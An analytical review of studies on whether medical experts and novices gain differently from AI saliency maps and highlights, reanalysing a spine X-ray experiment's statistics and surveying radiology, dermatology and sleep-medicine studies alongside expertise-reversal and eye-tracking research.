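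The review's wording also became broader. Its summary called the participants "radiologists", although half were spine surgeons, and its conclusion called them "people". The experiment compared specialists with more than about five years' experience to specialists with less. It included no medical students, general practitioners or patients, whom most readers would think of as the non-experts.

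## Does that experiment show that experts and novices need different maps?

To support Müller's claim, someone would have to show that the choice of map made a bigger difference to one experience group than to the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Famiglini and colleagues didn't make that comparison, but they published enough numbers for a rough one.

### The missing comparison

An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups being significantly different. Gelman (2005), a statistician, illustrated this with two invented experiments. One finds an effect of 25 and the other an effect of 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 10. The first effect is highly significant and the second is not. The difference between them is 15, but its standard error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14, because both estimates are uncertain.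 A difference that barely exceeds its own standard error could easily be due to chance. Gelman and Stern developed the point in *The American Statistician* in 2006, and thought the mistake so common that students and practitioners needed a specific warning.

The same arithmetic works for the spine experiment. Experienced doctors scored 6.9 points higher with fine maps, with a p-value of .021 before adjustment. That p-value corresponds to an estimate about 2.3 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 3.0 points. Repeating this for the other results gives:

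| Comparison | 5 years or more (standard error) | Under 5 years (standard error) | Gap between groups (standard error) | p for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine minus coarse | 6.9 (3.0) | 1.3 (3.1) | 5.6 (4.3) | about .19 |
| Traditional minus semantic | 4.1 (2.8) | 9.7 (2.9) | 5.6 (4.1) | about .17 |

Neither gap is statistically significant. For granularity, the data are compatible with anything from a 14-point larger benefit for experienced doctors to a 3-point larger benefit for less experienced ones.

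The experiment could have missed a real difference, as tests for interactions often do. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, note that researchers sometimes relax the threshold from .05 to .10 for this reason, provided they agree on it in advance. Neither gap would be significant at .10 either.

The experiment also doesn't show that granularity makes no difference to less experienced doctors. *Interaction effect*, a guide to this kind of analysis, warns that a non-significant result in one group does not mean the effect is absent there. The published 95% interval for the less experienced doctors runs from −3.7 to +7.5 points, which includes the 6.9 points that the experienced doctors gained.

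### Four answers out of 72

The gaps look even smaller as counts of X-rays. Famiglini and colleagues don't report how many doctors were in each experience group, but the published overall advantage of fine maps, 4.1 points, is halfway between the 1.3 and 6.9 points for the two groups, which implies eight doctors in each. With nine X-rays per doctor, each group gave 72 answers with fine maps and 72 with coarse ones. The experienced doctors must have given five more correct answers with fine maps than with coarse ones, and the less experienced doctors one more.

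The colouring results are consistent with four doctors in each combination of experience and colour scheme, which again makes 72 answers per combination. Among less experienced doctors, those with traditional colours gave seven more correct answers than those with semantic colours. Among experienced doctors, the difference was three answers.

Each gap is therefore four answers out of 72, or 5.6 percentage points. That is half an X-ray out of nine per doctor for granularity, and one out of 18 for colouring. If two experienced doctors had each missed one more X-ray with a fine map, and two less experienced doctors had each got one more right, the two groups would have gained equally from fine maps.

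These counts are a reconstruction, but they match the published differences to within a tenth of a point. They also suggest that the overall figure for traditional colours, 4.9 points, is a mistake. Ten extra correct answers out of 144 would be 6.9 points, which is also the average of the separate results for fine and coarse maps.

### Other explanations for the gaps

Even a significant gap might have had little to do with the maps. No X-ray appeared with both fine and coarse maps, so the effect of a map can't be separated from the peculiarities of its X-ray. One X-ray could produce the whole granularity gap. If the fine set contained an unusual fracture that all eight experienced doctors recognised but only four of the others did, that X-ray alone would create a gap of four answers, even if nobody had looked at the map.

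The doctors rated the two sets as similarly difficult, so Famiglini and colleagues concluded that differences in performance "can confidently be attributed to the type of features" in the maps. This conclusion is too strong. The doctors rated each case while they could see the map, so a helpful map could have made a hard case seem easier. Two sets can also be equally difficult on average while one contains more cases where experience helps.

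The colouring result could be due to the text that only the traditional group had. If less experienced doctors relied more on the AI's verdict, they would have been at a greater disadvantage when they had to read it from the hue. Adding a caption would then fix the problem, and everyone could use the same map.

Each colour group also contained different people. With four less experienced doctors per colour, one unusually weak reader in the semantic group could account for much of the seven-answer difference. A statistical test can allow for such chance differences if the doctors were randomly assigned, but it is unclear whether they were. The researchers' ranking of the study doesn't settle this, because level 4 of their hierarchy is for randomised experiments and level 5 is for experiments that lack full randomisation.

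Without a no-map condition, we also can't tell whether fine maps helped the experienced doctors or coarse ones distracted them. There may be unpublished data on this. Sixteen doctors and 18 X-rays make 288 diagnoses, but the researchers report 576 evaluations, exactly twice as many. The caption to their workflow diagram mentions an initial judgement and a final decision after using the map, which would explain the doubling. However, the main text describes a single diagnosis with the AI's answer on screen. If the doctors did make initial judgements without help, those would provide the missing baseline and a measure of each doctor's skill.

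The descriptions of the participants are inconsistent too. The researchers call all 16 doctors "orthopedists" in the results section, although half were radiologists. A doctor with exactly five years' experience would belong to the more experienced group according to the methods section, but to the less experienced group according to the results table. The researchers also don't say how many surgeons were in each experience group. If most of the experienced doctors were surgeons, a difference between specialties could look like an effect of experience.

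### How 16 doctors became 100

The p-values behind the rough comparison above are probably too small. Famiglini and colleagues used the bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result would vary by chance. Software draws a random sample from the actual scores, putting each score back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates the result for each of many such samples (1,000 in this study) and measures how much the results vary.

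A new sample is normally the same size as the original. Famiglini and colleagues had one accuracy score per doctor in each condition, so 16 at most, but they drew samples of 100. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains that oversized samples are a legitimate way to estimate what a larger study might find, but the resulting intervals imply more precision than the data provide. Because the chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, drawing 100 scores from a group of eight can make a result look about 3.5 times as precise as it is.

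The researchers also balanced the samples by case difficulty, the AI's accuracy and the doctors' accuracy. But the doctors' accuracy is the outcome of the experiment, so balancing on it may have removed some of the variation that the method was supposed to measure.

Because the researchers calculated Cohen's d from the original scores, it is possible to check the colouring results with an ordinary t-test, which takes account of the real number of doctors:

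| Traditional minus semantic | Doctors per colour | Cohen's d | Published p, unadjusted | p from a t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors | 8 | 1.009 | .0001 | .06 |
| Under 5 years | 4 | 1.2 | .001 | .14 |
| 5 years or more | 4 | 0.66 | .147 | .39 |

None of these results would be significant. The granularity result for experienced doctors is harder to check because each doctor used both kinds of map, so the p-value depends on how strongly the doctors' two scores were correlated. It would be about .13 with no correlation and about .045 with a correlation of 0.5. On the same assumptions, the p-value for the gap between experience groups rises from .19 to between .3 and .5 for granularity, and from .17 to about .45 for colouring.

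The published intervals are also odd, because four of the 18 don't contain the difference they are meant to describe. One of the four is for the key result, that experienced doctors gained 6.9 points from fine maps. Its interval runs from 8.0 to 11.9. Famiglini and colleagues attribute such cases to sampling variability. But Hesterberg explains that bootstrap results normally centre on the observed value, so the balancing or a later correction is more likely to have shifted them.

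This interval doesn't contain its own estimate, so it is hard to treat as strong evidence that the groups differ, even though it doesn't overlap with the interval for less experienced doctors, which ends at 7.5. If the intervals were reliable, they would also undermine the other half of Müller's claim. For experienced doctors, the interval for traditional colours runs from 3.0 to 8.1 points in favour of those colours, which would mean that colouring mattered to both groups.

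### What the researchers concede

Famiglini and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other diagnostic tasks, and that the best layer probably depends on the task, the network and the method for making the maps. They also list the small number of X-rays and the readers' varied expertise as limitations. They suggest that other researchers use their effect sizes to plan larger studies.

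The researchers adjusted for multiple tests, but that can't correct p-values that were too small to begin with. They present the oversized samples as a way to avoid missing real effects, but these samples also make chance differences more likely to look real.

The experiment mainly tested which layer and colours worked best overall, and expertise was a secondary question. Its 16 specialists are still a respectable number for this field, since most of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed had ten or fewer.

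### What a fair test would need

The published effect sizes give a rough idea of how many doctors such a test would need. For granularity, where each doctor uses both kinds of map, the number in each experience group is approximately:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2\sigma^2(1-r)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here Δ is the gap between the groups (0.056), σ is the spread of scores among doctors, and *r* is the correlation between a doctor's scores with the two kinds of map. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a significance threshold of .05 and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power). Based on the results for experienced doctors, σ is about 0.08. The formula then gives 32 doctors per group if *r* is 0.5 and 64 if it is zero. With eight per group, the original experiment had at best about a 30% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

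These numbers are probably too low. The less experienced doctors' scores were more spread out (about 0.127), so the study would need between 57 and 113 doctors per group. The true gap may also be smaller than 5.6 points. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn that small studies tend to overestimate effects, because only large effects reach significance in them. If the true gap were half as big, the study would need four times as many doctors. Testing colouring would take about 104 doctors per group if each doctor saw only one colour scheme, as in the original experiment, so it would be better to show every doctor both.

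A good design would rotate the maps across the X-rays. Suppose the researchers divided 80 X-rays into five sets of 16. Each doctor would see four of the sets with a different kind of map for each, and the fifth with no map. The AI's verdict would appear as text in all five. The researchers would randomly assign doctors to different pairings of sets and conditions, so that every X-ray appeared in all five conditions but no doctor saw it twice. An unusual fracture would then affect all the conditions equally.

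The researchers would also need a better measure of expertise than a five-year cut-off. Godolphin and colleagues caution that a different threshold can produce different results, so analysing years of practice as a number would be safer. The doctors should also read a separate set of X-rays without AI, to measure their skill independently of the main test. Each experience group should have a similar mix of surgeons and radiologists.

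A mixed model could then analyse all the answers together, allowing for the fact that some doctors are better than others and some X-rays harder. Leaving out colouring and the condition without a map, it might look like this:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{correct}_{ij}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F_{ij} + \beta_2 E_i + \beta_3 F_{ij}E_i + u_i + s_i F_{ij} + v_j$$

The left side is the chance that doctor *i* gets X-ray *j* right, converted to a scale without upper or lower limits. *F* is 1 for a fine map and 0 for a coarse one, and *E* is the doctor's expertise. *u* is the doctor's general ability, *v* is how easy the X-ray is, and *s* lets doctors differ in how much they gain from fine maps. The interaction term β₃ measures how much the benefit of a fine map changes with expertise. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend mixed models for repeated measurements on the same people, but warn that such models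 are easy to misuse.

If β₃ clearly differed from zero, that would mean expertise changes how much granularity matters. To show that people need different maps, the study would also have to find that fine maps work better for experts and coarse maps work better for novices. The study would be large but not unrealistic, since Yu and colleagues had data from 140 radiologists.

### Studies since 2024

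No replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest follow-up, by Pe and colleagues, used the same X-rays and was published online in June 2025. They didn't test whether the maps improved diagnosis, and they wrote that this still needs to be tested.

Other recent studies compare groups with different levels of expertise but address different questions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which junior and senior radiologists used AI with and without heatmaps. That comparison can't show whether either group would do better with finer heatmaps. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the effects of several forms of AI explanation in skin disease diagnosis varied with the user's expertise.

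Some of the researchers behind the spine experiment also tested a system that presents contrasting explanations instead of a single verdict. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues found that experienced users became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = .045), while less experienced users benefited less, possibly because the extra information overwhelmed them. Such overload would be a reason to give novices simpler explanations, but the p-value covers only the experienced users, so it can't establish that the two groups differed.

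## Do specialists or non-specialists gain more from a highlighted region?

The spine experiment had no condition without a map, so it can't show which doctors gain more from having a region marked. Some larger experiments come closer to answering this, because the researchers gave doctors the same advice with and without a highlighted region.

Such experiments can measure the gain from the AI's answer and the additional gain from the highlight. Suppose a doctor gets 70% of cases right alone, 78% with the AI's answer, and 80% with the answer and a highlight. She has gained eight points from the answer and two from the highlight. Researchers who only compare doctors working alone with doctors who have both can't tell how much of the gain came from the highlight.

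An AI's advice and its highlighted regions could help different people. Advice helps doctors whose own answers are worse than the AI's, and they are more likely to be novices. A highlight adds something only if the doctor didn't know where to look or wanted to see the evidence before believing the answer. It can also help an expert who can't find a subtle fracture.

### Arrows on chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, recruited 223 physicians in the United States and Canada: 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read chest X-rays with little formal training. Each physician reviewed eight patients' X-rays, along with a short history, written findings and a proposed diagnosis. In about half the cases, chosen at random, arrows pointed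 at the area that led to the diagnosis. Because every case included the diagnosis, the experiment isolates the effect of the arrows.

With arrows, non-radiologists were 5.66 percentage points more accurate (p = .042) and radiologists were 3.41 points more accurate (p = .120). That is about one more correct answer in every 18 X-rays for non-radiologists and one in every 29 for radiologists. The researchers concluded that non-radiologists benefited considerably and radiologists did not benefit significantly.

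As in the spine experiment, the researchers didn't test whether the effect of the arrows differed between the groups. Their statistical model included expertise, but not its interaction with the arrows. The same rough calculation as before gives a difference of 2.3 points between the groups' effects, with a standard error of 3.5 (p about .5). The researchers had hoped for 128 physicians in each group and acknowledge that they could have missed small effects, especially between the two professions.

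The radiologists also had less room to improve. Suppose an arrow multiplies every doctor's odds of being right by 1.5. Someone who starts at 80% goes from odds of 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, or 85.7%. Someone who starts at 90% goes from 9 to 1 to 13.5 to 1, or 93.1%. These gains of 5.7 and 3.1 points are close to those of the two groups, even though the arrow improves both doctors' odds by the same factor. Gaube and colleagues suspected such a ceiling. On the one X-ray that physicians found much harder than the others, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists substantially too.

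The researchers also suggest an explanation more closely tied to expertise. Radiologists may already have known where to look from the written findings, while the other physicians may have found an arrow easier to follow than the words. If so, the experiment probably understates how much a highlight helps a specialist in ordinary use, because many programs display only a label and a probability beside the map, neither of which shows where to look.

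The result is hard to apply to saliency maps computed from a neural network, which often don't point at the right place for the right reason. The arrows in this study did, because a senior radiologist made them and six others checked the materials.

The proposed diagnosis was also correct every time, and the researchers counted physicians as accurate if they agreed with it. The results would therefore look the same whether the arrows made physicians better at reading X-rays or just more likely to agree. The experiment also can't show how the arrows would affect physicians when the proposed diagnosis is wrong.

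Only about half of the physicians believed that the advice came from an AI. The others read that it came from an experienced radiologist. The published model implies that arrows multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.3 when the advice was attributed to the radiologist, but only by about 1.3 when it was attributed to the AI. The difference was not significant (p = .139), but the evidence for the arrows is weaker in the AI condition, which matters more here.

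Non-radiologists also rated the quality of the advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale when it came with arrows (p = .011), compared with 0.11 points higher for radiologists (p = .195). Neither group became noticeably more confident in its diagnoses.

Expertise in this experiment means specialty, not seniority, so an emergency physician with thirty years in practice would count as a non-expert. The non-radiologists had been in practice slightly longer on average (10.8 years) than the radiologists (9.5 years). Yet *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as showing that clinicians "with less experience" gained the most from explanations.

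### Outlines on skin lesions

Comparing dermatologists is a better test of seniority, because they all have the same specialty. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 magnified photographs of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. The dermatologists first did this with only the AI's verdict to help them. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with the verdict and an explanation that named the features behind it and outlined where the AI had found them.

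Adding the explanation to the verdict raised the dermatologists' balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = .013). Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages of melanomas and harmless moles that they classified correctly. The gain amounts to less than half an extra lesion classified correctly per dermatologist, out of 16. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

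Among 61 of the dermatologists, years of experience had no clear correlation with improvement (−0.08, p = .55). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.18. A strong link is therefore unlikely, but a modest one in either direction is possible, with somewhat more room for less experienced dermatologists to have gained more.

A bigger concern is that the dermatologists saw the same 16 photographs in the same order in both rounds, always with the explanations in the second. The researchers cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have already seen. But people can get better at a task without remembering the pictures, and no group repeated the test with the verdict alone, so practice could account for some or all of the 2.8 points. It could also hide a link with experience, for example if juniors improved through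 practice while seniors improved through the explanations.

Some of the same researchers had found a link a year earlier. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, used three rounds, which makes it possible to separate the two gains:

| Round | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 66.2% |
| AI's verdict | 72.3% |
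| AI's verdict and explanation | 73.2% |

The verdict added 6.1 points and the explanation added 0.9, but the explanation's gain was not significant (p = .34). The neurosurgeons in Ud Din and colleagues' review showed the same pattern.

In this experiment, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying device) gained slightly more from the explanations (correlation 0.2, p = .03, 116 participants). Those who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group when they saw only the AI's verdict, but their accuracy fell the most when an explanation was added. The researchers concluded that experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and less experienced ones from AI without explanations.

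That is the reverse of what Gaube and colleagues reported for non-specialists, but it may be partly due to chance, like the spurious link Yu and colleagues found in their own data. Those who rarely used dermoscopy may have happened to do unusually well in the second round, so a typical third round would have looked like a decline.

Another reason for the discrepancy, according to the 2025 paper, is that the two experiments defined experience differently. In 2024 the researchers asked how often clinicians used dermoscopy and whether they took part in research on it. In 2025 they asked how long clinicians had been dermatologists. Someone can practise dermatology for twenty years and seldom use a dermatoscope, so the 2024 measure is probably closer to skill at this task.

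The plausible ranges for the two correlations overlap (the 2024 range was 0.02 to 0.37), so there may be no real discrepancy to explain. If there is one, the type of explanation may also have contributed. The 2024 system listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones, while the 2025 system gave only the one with the highest confidence. Perhaps experienced clinicians could ignore the doubtful features and others could not, in which case trimming the list would remove their advantage.

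Both experiments showed the highlighted regions with words, and neither tested the outlines alone. A dermatologist who sees an outline labelled "grey patterns" knows which feature it is meant to mark, information that an ordinary heatmap doesn't provide.

### Boxes compared with typical examples

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians working with AI. Only a few of the studies looked at expertise and explanations together. In one of these, a chest X-ray experiment, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain.

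That summary covers only half of the result. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency physicians. Some saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the proposed disease beside the patient's own. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can compare the two types but can't show whether a box is better than no explanation.

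When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. How much better the boxes were depended on both specialty and the confidence that the AI displayed. These figures, converted from the published estimates, give the factor by which boxes multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with examples:

| Physicians | AI 80–94% confident | AI 65–79% confident |
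|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 1.8 (not significant) | 3.1 |
| Internal and emergency medicine | 5.1 | 1.1 (not significant) |

Unlike most researchers in this area, the team tested the interaction directly. It was significant (p = .04 after adjustment for multiple tests), but it involved the AI's confidence as well as the kind of explanation and specialty. If the two confidence levels count equally, boxes multiplied the odds by about 2.3 on average for both radiologists and everyone else.

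Both the AI and its boxes were simulated. Three radiologists drew the boxes, making them tighter when the stated confidence was high. So the non-radiologists benefited from tight boxes and the radiologists from loose ones. If anything, this is the opposite of the idea that experts need finer maps than novices do.

It isn't strong evidence against that idea, though, because several things changed at once. At high confidence, the boxes were tighter, the examples were more typical of the disease, and the number on the screen was more reassuring. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists were easily swayed by a high-confidence box, while radiologists were especially sceptical of a low-confidence example. If so, the size of the box had little effect.

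Most participants were residents (doctors still in specialist training), and half had practiced for three years or less. As in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, "expert" referred to their department, not to long experience.

### Can specialists gain anything?

Kraft and colleagues provide some evidence from sleep medicine that explanations can help specialists, despite the non-significant results for radiologists that have encouraged the opposite view. They asked eight professionals to find arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain activity and other signals. Sometimes the AI gave the professionals only its answers. At other times it also showed how confident it was and highlighted the signals and moments that had most influenced each detection, much as a saliency map does for an image.

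When the professionals used the AI to check scoring they had already done, their median performance at finding individual arousals was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the plain one, though they also took longer. The transparent version therefore helped them beyond the AI's advice alone, but the confidence scores may have been responsible. The experiment included no novices, so we can't tell whether they would have gained more.

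### Who gains from the advice itself

Researchers have much more often compared experts and novices on AI assistance as a whole. Jackson and colleagues found 17 studies that compared the two groups' performance. AI helped both groups about equally in nine of them, non-experts more in six, and experts more in two. The reviewers reasonably take this as a sign that experts may benefit less, but the most common result was no clear difference.

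The reviewers tallied explanations separately. Of 13 studies that tested whether an explanation improved clinicians' performance, five found that it did, six found no effect, and two found that it made performance worse. None of these 13 results shows who benefited. The reviewers required at least 30 participants, which excluded many studies and would have excluded the spine experiment, which had 16.

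*Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* illustrates why novices often gain from advice. The AI alone had an accuracy of 0.79. Inexperienced residents scored 0.72 without it and 0.76 with it (p = .02), while experienced residents scored 0.82 both with and without it. Because the AI was more accurate than the inexperienced residents, they could improve just by agreeing with it more often, without understanding why it was right. It was slightly less accurate than the experienced residents, so they could not improve in the same way.

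The residents began to agree with each other much more. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.17 to 0.53 among the inexperienced residents and from 0.37 to 0.52 among the experienced ones. We would expect this if they were all moving towards the same advice.

Reviews of fracture detection and cancer imaging describe a similar advantage for juniors. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports that less experienced readers generally gained the most accuracy, while specialists tended to benefit in other ways, such as noticing subtle injuries or reading faster. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports larger gains for less experienced readers in several of the 13 studies with usable data, but many of the experience groups consisted of a single person.

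The gain in accuracy does not always shrink steadily as expertise increases. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, senior residents gained the most, at 4.3 points, compared with 3.1 for junior residents and 1.6 for consultants. Without AI, consultants were about six points more accurate than both groups of residents, who were almost level with each other, so the senior residents' extra few years of training had not yet made much difference.

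In another small study, specialists gained more from AI assistance than trainees did. Ten readers looked for the hyperdense artery sign, an unusually bright artery on a CT scan that can reveal the clot behind a stroke. According to *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT*, assistance raised the specialists' AUC from 0.71 to 0.83 and the trainees' from 0.73 to 0.80. The AI marked regions on the scan, and the researchers take the improvement as a sign that people can see the clot once prompted to look there. Location plausibly matters a great deal in this task, and the specialists started no better than the trainees. But the readers had either all of the assistance or none of it, so we don't know how much the marked regions helped.

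Some studies compare how accurate juniors and seniors are with AI, not how much each group gains from it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* pooled earlier studies and found that juniors with AI still performed worse than seniors with AI, after allowing for the type of scan. Juniors could have gained more than seniors, less, or the same amount. Yu and colleagues likewise found that radiologists who were more accurate alone usually remained more accurate with AI.

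Their figures also show that experience did little to predict who would benefit. They measured each radiologist's error as the distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, between the radiologist's probability for a finding and the consensus of five specialists. When the researchers sorted the radiologists by how much they had actually gained with AI, the upper half's error fell by 0.47 points on average and the lower half's rose by 0.36.

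They then tried to predict this split from the radiologists' backgrounds. The group that was predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the group that was predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. These radiologists didn't have highlights. Highlights might have changed the pattern, but that claim would need evidence from an experiment that included them.

Only Gaube and colleagues and the two melanoma experiments compare the same advice with and without a highlight across levels of expertise. Gaube and colleagues' estimate favours non-specialists, one melanoma experiment favours neither group, and the other favours experienced clinicians. All three estimates are weak. The difference between specialists and non-specialists looks larger in the wider literature mainly because most of those studies measure the effect of the advice rather than the highlight.

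| Study | Kind of expertise | Kind of highlight | Gain measured | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Specialty | Arrows placed by a radiologist | Highlight | Non-radiologists +5.7 points, radiologists +3.4; gap not tested |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Years as a dermatologist | Outlines with named features | Explanation | No correlation with gain (−0.08) |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | Use of dermoscopy | Outlines with named features | Explanation | Experienced clinicians gained slightly more (0.2) |
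| X-ray experiment in Jackson and colleagues' review | Specialty | Boxes drawn by radiologists | Boxes instead of examples | Depended on the AI's confidence; about equal on average |
| Kraft and colleagues | Professionals only | Highlighted signals, with confidence scores | Explanation | No novices to compare |
| Yu and colleagues | Years, chest specialism, AI use, measured skill | None | Advice | None of the four reliably predicted gain |
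| *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* | Experience among residents | Not tested separately | AI assistance as a whole | Inexperienced +0.04, experienced no change |
| *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* | Seniority | Not tested separately | AI assistance as a whole | Junior residents +3.1 points, senior residents +4.3, consultants +1.6 |
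| *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* | Specialists and trainees | Regions marked by the AI | Advice and highlight together | Specialists +0.12 AUC, trainees +0.07 |

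## Why would knowledge of a field change what a map can tell someone?

The experiments on highlighted regions don't settle whether experts or novices gain more from them. Two accounts of how knowledge affects a person looking at an image could explain a difference, but one implies that experts gain more and the other that novices do.

According to the interpretation account, a map shows only a location, and the reader needs knowledge of the field to turn that location into a finding. Experts should therefore gain more from a precise map, because they know what a mark on that exact spot could mean. Famiglini and colleagues offered this as the first of two explanations for their results.

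According to the redundancy account, experts already know where to look, so a map repeats what they have seen and takes up some of their attention. This idea comes from research on teaching. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed evidence that techniques which work very well for inexperienced learners can stop working for more experienced ones, or even hold them back.

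The usual explanation is that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is limited. Guidance frees some of it for a novice, but someone who already knows the material has to use some of it to read the guidance and match it with what she knows, for no benefit. In an experiment by Kalyuga and colleagues, apprentices who had already trained in machine drilling learned most from a diagram without text. Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011), in *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations*, cite this experiment as a case where help designed for beginners got in the way.

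The closest thing to a saliency map in this research is "signalling", the use of cues such as colour to link a text to the matching parts of a picture. Richter, Scheiter and Eitel, in *Data for meta-analysis*, pooled 27 studies with 2,464 participants and found that signals improved learning by a small to medium amount (r = 0.17), particularly for people who knew little about the subject.

These learners are very different from a spine surgeon. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that "expertise" in this research means narrow knowledge of a particular task rather than high-level professional skill. The apprentices, for example, counted as experienced because they had taken some training. The research is also mostly about what people learn from a lesson, whereas a doctor using a saliency map is trying to get one diagnosis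 right.

### One X-ray under both accounts

Suppose a woman has fallen off a ladder, and an X-ray of her lower back shows that the upper front corner of one vertebra has sunk by a few millimetres. An AI classifies the X-ray as a fracture. A fine saliency map marks the corner, while a coarse one covers the whole vertebra and the disc above it.

On the interpretation account, an experienced surgeon sees the fine mark and knows that many healthy people have slightly wedge-shaped vertebrae in this area, so she checks for something that would distinguish a fracture from a normal shape, such as a step in the bone's outline. With the coarse map, she would have had to guess which of several structures had influenced the model. A newly qualified doctor sees the same fine mark but doesn't know how much wedging is normal. He learns only that something is wrong around there, which the coarse map would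 also have shown him.

According to the redundancy account, the surgeon noticed the corner within a second or two. Either map draws her attention back to a place she has already judged, and she may waste time wondering why the red extends over the disc. The newly qualified doctor was still comparing the vertebrae one by one, so either map spares him the rest of the search.

The accounts are compatible to some extent, because they concern different steps. A doctor has to find the right spot and then recognise what is there. If *F* is the chance of finding it unaided and *R* is the chance of recognising the damage once looking at it, the chance of a correct diagnosis is *F* × *R* without a map. A map that always marks the right spot raises this to *R*, a gain of *R* × (1 − *F*). With some invented numbers:

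| Reader | Finds the spot | Recognises the damage | Correct without map | Correct with map | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Doctor in training | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The doctor in training gains the most, because he knows enough to use the location but not enough to find it reliably. So whether "novices" gain more than experts could depend on whether the researchers recruited students or junior doctors, and on how subtle the damage on the X-ray is. If it were so subtle that the specialist had only a 50% chance of finding it, her gain would be 0.48, the largest of all. This might be why arrows seemed to help even the radiologists on the hardest X-ray in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues.

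The discussion so far covers only whether a map shows the right place. According to the interpretation account, a fine map could also raise *R* by narrowing down what the doctor has to judge, but this would help only people who know what to check for.

One way to compare the accounts would be to show doctors an X-ray without a map, track their eyes, and ask for a diagnosis. The researchers would then add a map and ask again. The two accounts predict different results:

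| Comparison | Interpretation account | Redundancy account |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who had already looked at the marked spot | A fine map still improves some of their diagnoses | The map improves nothing and may slow them down |
| Fine map against coarse map | Experts do better with the fine one, novices do about equally well | Experts do about equally well with either |
| Any accurate map against none | Novices gain little, because they can't interpret the spot | Novices gain the most |
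| Map with the feature named, against map alone | Novices gain a lot from the name | Experts gain nothing from the name |

The spine experiment fits the interpretation account in the second row, and the arrows on chest X-rays fit the redundancy account in the third, but the evidence for both is weak. Neither experiment tracked the doctors' eyes, so we don't know which doctors had already found the spot.

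### How experts look at images

Other researchers have tracked experts' eyes for decades, mostly in studies that didn't involve AI. They count fixations, the short pauses the eye makes on one place. Gegenfurtner and colleagues pooled 73 sets of data on 819 experts, 187 people of intermediate skill and 893 novices, who looked at material ranging from X-rays to football scenes.

The pooled studies support the common observation that experts get a quick overall impression. Radiologists can detect cancer in a mammogram in a fraction of a second, too fast to inspect it piece by piece. According to Kundel and colleagues' holistic model, experts first take in the whole image, including parts outside the centre of their vision, and then examine finer details. As this theory predicts, experts' eyes make longer jumps and reach the important areas sooner.

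People also often say that experts need fewer fixations, but the meta-analysis shows that this is only partly true. The figures below are correlations, and a positive one means that the number was higher for experts than for novices:

| Measure | Correlation | Sets of data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations, whole image | −0.04 | 43 |
| Number of fixations on relevant areas | 0.53 | 8 |
| Number of fixations on irrelevant areas | −0.31 | 3 |
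| Length of each fixation on relevant areas | 0.27 | 15 |
| Length of each fixation on irrelevant areas | −0.43 | 8 |
| Time taken to reach a relevant area | −0.31 | 7 |
| Length of jumps between fixations | 0.30 | 8 |

Experts and novices paused about equally often overall, though experts paused less on still images (−0.22). They differed more in where they paused. A typical expert looked at the relevant areas more often than roughly nine out of ten novices (a correlation of 0.53).

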